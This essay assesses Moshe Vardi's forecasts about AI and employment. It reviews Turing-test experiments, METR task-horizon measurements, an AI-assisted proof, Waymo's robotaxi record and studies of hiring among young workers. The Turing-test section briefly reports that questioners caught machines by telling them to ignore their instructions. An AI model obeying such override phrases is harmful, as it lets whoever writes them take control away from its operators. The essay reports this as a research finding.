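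Autor responded to the claim that "this time is different" by saying that "every time is different". In a lecture quoted in Reason's *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs* (2017), he said that people had repeatedly warned for 200 years that work would run out, and that such predictions struck him as "arrogant".

The economist Robin Hanson preferred to bet on whether software was about to take over many more jobs. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he reasoned that firms would then have to buy a lot more computer hardware. Computers and electronics had fallen from 2.3 per cent of the American economy in 1997 to 1.56 per cent in 2012. Hanson offered 20-to-1 odds that the share would not rise above 5 per cent by 2025, and nobody accepted. At those odds the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such a rise above about 5 per cent, so the lack of takers is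 at least a little embarrassing for people who expected a boom soon.

It bears much less on Vardi's forecast, which was for 2045, and he had ruled out major displacement in the near term. Hanson's measure can also miss automation, because hardware's share of the economy will not rise if hardware gets cheaper as fast as firms buy more of it, however many jobs it takes over.

### A life of leisure

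Some people told Vardi that losing all this work would be good news. John Maynard Keynes had imagined in 1930 that by 2030 most people would work 15 hours a week and spend the rest of their time mostly on leisure. Vardi replied in *The Atlantic* that if machines can do almost everything, even the 15 hours may not be needed, and that the economy would need radical restructuring before billions of people could afford to live this way. By 2016 he was calling a basic income guarantee, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not, the only serious proposal under discussion.

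His main objection was that he believed work is essential to human well-being. "I do not find the prospect of leisure-only life appealing," he wrote in 2015. He compared a future of government subsidies and entertainment to the bread and circuses of ancient Rome, and he asked whether people could be happy back in the Garden of Eden, with plenty to eat and nothing to do. He told ASME that the first thing we ask a stranger is "What do you do?"

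That question is common where nearly everyone needs a job, but people might ask something else if nobody did. Unemployed people today are often unhappy, but they are also short of money and surrounded by people who have work, so their experience is a poor guide to a world where few people work but everyone has an income. Vardi's fellow panellists in February 2016 were less worried than he was about that prospect. The physicist Max Tegmark suggested that "maybe we need to let go of the obsession that we all need jobs".

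## How the claims stand in December 2026

Vardi forecast that machines will be able to do much of human work by 2045, which is still nineteen years away. The dates set for several older predictions have already passed, and there is now good evidence about how his own are going.

### Passing for a person

Turing's forecast has come true, about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific play the imitation game. In each game, the questioner messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes.

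The machines were three recent language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games the researchers told the model little more than to convince the questioner that it was human. In others they also gave it a persona, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. Over 1,023 games, questioners picked the machine this often:

| Machine | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
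|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Turing's forecast requires a machine to fool questioners in at least 30 per cent of games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did that overall even without the persona. But 30 per cent is not very demanding, since ELIZA came within three points of it among the Prolific volunteers. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a more personal version of the game, points out that Turing's figure of 70 per cent correct identifications was a prediction about the year 2000, not a pass mark. Jones and Bergen say a machine passes if questioners can't reliably tell it from a person, which puts the mark at about 50 per cent. Both models passed with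 the persona, and questioners chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

Turing's storage estimate was much further off. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion numbers, which at 16 bits each need about 6,500 times the storage he estimated.

The experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning than Turing might have hoped, because questioners made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that such systems could take over parts of jobs that consist of short conversations. This counts against Vardi's view in 2013 that machines able to make persuasive cold calls were very far off, though a typed chat is easier to fake than a phone call.

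Turing did not expect a machine to succeed at the full game before 2052, so it is too early to judge his forecast. Questioners in San Diego did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Experts with an hour to try such tricks might do much better.

### Long tasks and a famous proof

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can finish. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and give the same tasks to the model. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was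 doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the recent gains more impressive, because they are all above 30 minutes.

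It is less clear how far the results apply to ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

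Machines have done best in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Computers can now clearly do this, 59 years after the deadline, although Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end.

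Proofs suit current methods unusually well. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the successful ones. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a Lean proof or a program. McCarthy's worry about chess therefore applies to proofs too. But Deep Blue's search was of no use outside chess, whereas large language models now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. That range is much better evidence of general ability than Vardi had in 2012.

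Machines still cannot do "any work a man can do", so Simon's prediction, which had failed by 1985 at the latest, would also fail today. These tests all take place on a computer, so they don't measure whether a machine can clear restaurant tables, the job that Vardi thought too expensive to automate. His forecast for 2045 is not yet due. Machines have already made most of the progress it requires in desk work with checkable results, and the best evidence on physical work comes from driving.

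### Driving

In 2016 Vardi correctly predicted that driverless cars would arrive "in the next 10 years". The American company Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

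It is too early to judge Vardi's longer forecast, that developed countries would ban human driving between 2041 and 2051. The safety figures help his case, because a legislature is more likely to ban human driving if people are clearly the more dangerous drivers. But his case suffered a setback on 11 November 2026, when California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Cars with a very good average record can still handle rare situations badly, and a regulator may care more about those situations than about the average.

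His forecast about jobs looks less likely to hold. In January 2013 he expected that within two decades, by about 2033, machines would take over much of the driving people do for a living. If a full-time taxi driver gives 100 rides a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides replace about 5,000 drivers. The United States had about 4 million professional drivers in 2016. Waymo could grow very quickly, and other companies are working on self-driving lorries, but taking over "much of" the driving in the next seven years would require an enormous expansion.

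### Who has lost work

Vardi also conceded in 2015 that machines were unlikely to displace much human labour in the following ten years or so. That prediction has held up. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI in American payroll data through June 2026. Vardi's *Atlantic* essay had relied on Brynjolfsson's earlier work.

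The data come from ADP, a payroll company, and cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the group most exposed to language models.

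Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people therefore had about 19 per cent fewer jobs in the exposed occupations than if employment there had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them, and there was no similar change in base pay.

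Whether AI caused the gap is uncertain, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. It is largest where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complements workers. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample.

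A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a larger problem. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report attributes these "missing" jobs to people whom firms never hired, and names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

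This total depends heavily on the trend chosen. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, chief economist of the same Burning Glass Institute, extended the growth of 2015 to 2019 instead and got a shortfall of about 3 million. The fall in actual employment is more certain. The economy has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while adding 4.4 million other jobs. Output in the main white-collar sectors has kept growing as their employment has shrunk, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). In 2016, Vardi pointed to the same combination in American manufacturing.

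Studies from France and Canada are less alarming. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

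These findings conflict less than they seem to. If an office with 1,000 employees normally loses and replaces 100 people a year, cutting hiring by 30 per cent leaves it with 970 employees a year later. A study of headcount would find a 3 per cent drop, which could easily be chance, while a study of hiring would find a 30 per cent drop. Most people aged 22 to 25 are recent hires, so the cut affects them first. Both the French and the American results fit this pattern.

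The results also depend on what each study compares. The Burning Glass method compares employment with an old trend, so if high interest rates made every firm hire fewer young people, it would count all those jobs as missing. The ADP study avoids this problem by comparing young people in exposed jobs with young people in other jobs. Statistics Canada's result suggests that a general slump in youth hiring explains a good deal of what happened in Canada. That doesn't rule out an effect of AI in the United States, where firms may also have adopted it differently.

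In 2016 Vardi said that half the world's population might not have a job within 30 years, or by 2046. The evidence so far supports a much smaller claim, that openings for young people in some office jobs have declined, with AI as a plausible partial cause.

### Tasks before jobs

Autor's point about tasks and jobs partly explains why employment has held up even though machines have improved greatly. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, gives the example of radiology. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet the country is short of radiologists. Besides looking for abnormalities in scans, radiologists check patient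 histories, decide what is urgent, talk to colleagues and sign reports.

Hinton predicted that AI would become good at reading scans and concluded that it would replace radiologists. There was a lot of truth in the prediction about capability, but the one about jobs was wrong. Radiology is a favourable case for workers, however, because an ageing population needs more scans, so demand grew while AI took over part of the work. A junior employee whose job is mostly to summarise documents has fewer other tasks to fall back on, and the firm may not want many more summaries.

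The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the change will be gradual. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Like electricity, AI has to get from invention to useful products and then into people's working habits, and each stage takes time. Narayanan allows that this could change if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, but even then he doesn't expect sudden mass unemployment. He does expect jobs to become radically different.

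Slow adoption is a good argument against predictions of mass unemployment next year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which also leaves little time for firms to adopt it. The argument is weaker against Vardi, because firms have nineteen more years until 2045 to reorganise their work around machines.

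### How Vardi's view has changed

Vardi says his interest in AI dates from 2011, when IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In an interview with Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi* (2025), he recalls that people had expected Deep Blue's win for years, but Watson's was a surprise and made him think AI might be closer than people supposed. The editorial came out in January 2012.

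Vardi has since become less willing to name dates and more concerned about whether people should build such machines at all. In a 2023 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Past and Present*, he criticised what he called "the Turing Gap". Turing had hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but never discussed what this would do to society. "'Could' does not imply 'should'!" Vardi wrote on the slide.

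In the 2025 interview he said that we don't understand human intelligence well enough to predict when machines will match it. Even about a year before ChatGPT's success, he wouldn't have guessed that it would come so soon. He still expects machines to match human intelligence eventually. In 2012 he based this on fifty years of progress, but now he argues that the brain is a biological machine, so we have "proof that human-level intelligence can exist in a relatively small box", and he wouldn't bet against people building such a machine from other materials. This argument is better because it doesn't require a trend to continue, though it gives no date.

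Vardi said his vision for AI was to "slow down". He wanted regulation like that for nuclear technology, and was willing to hold back risky innovation to get it. In 2012 he had been unsure about Bill Joy's call to give up some lines of research. He has since moved towards Joy's position, though he has not adopted it.

Vardi gave his most recent account on 4 October, in a Hebrew interview with Avi Blizovsky (2026) for the Israeli science site Hayadan. He expects AI to have a much greater effect than the internet did. He also fears that companies are investing far more than their revenues can justify, and that a burst bubble would do serious economic damage. He considers these views consistent because the internet changed everyday life after the dot-com crash. He cites Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the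 long run. The internet is a fair precedent, but Amara's law is too convenient, since a forecaster can use it to excuse any prediction that hasn't come true yet.

Vardi acknowledged that he had expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last. Instead, self-driving cars had advanced more slowly than he expected, and doctoral students in mathematical fields were asking him what would be left for them. He advised them to be flexible and agile. Seven weeks after his remarks, Alpöge and Claude's proof made the students' question more pressing.

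Autor's work on tacit knowledge helps explain the mistake. Most people find driving easy and higher mathematics hard, but drivers can't fully explain how they judge what a pedestrian is about to do, while mathematicians write their results in a form others can check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see a similar division in the payroll data, where employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on book knowledge and has grown faster among experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice.
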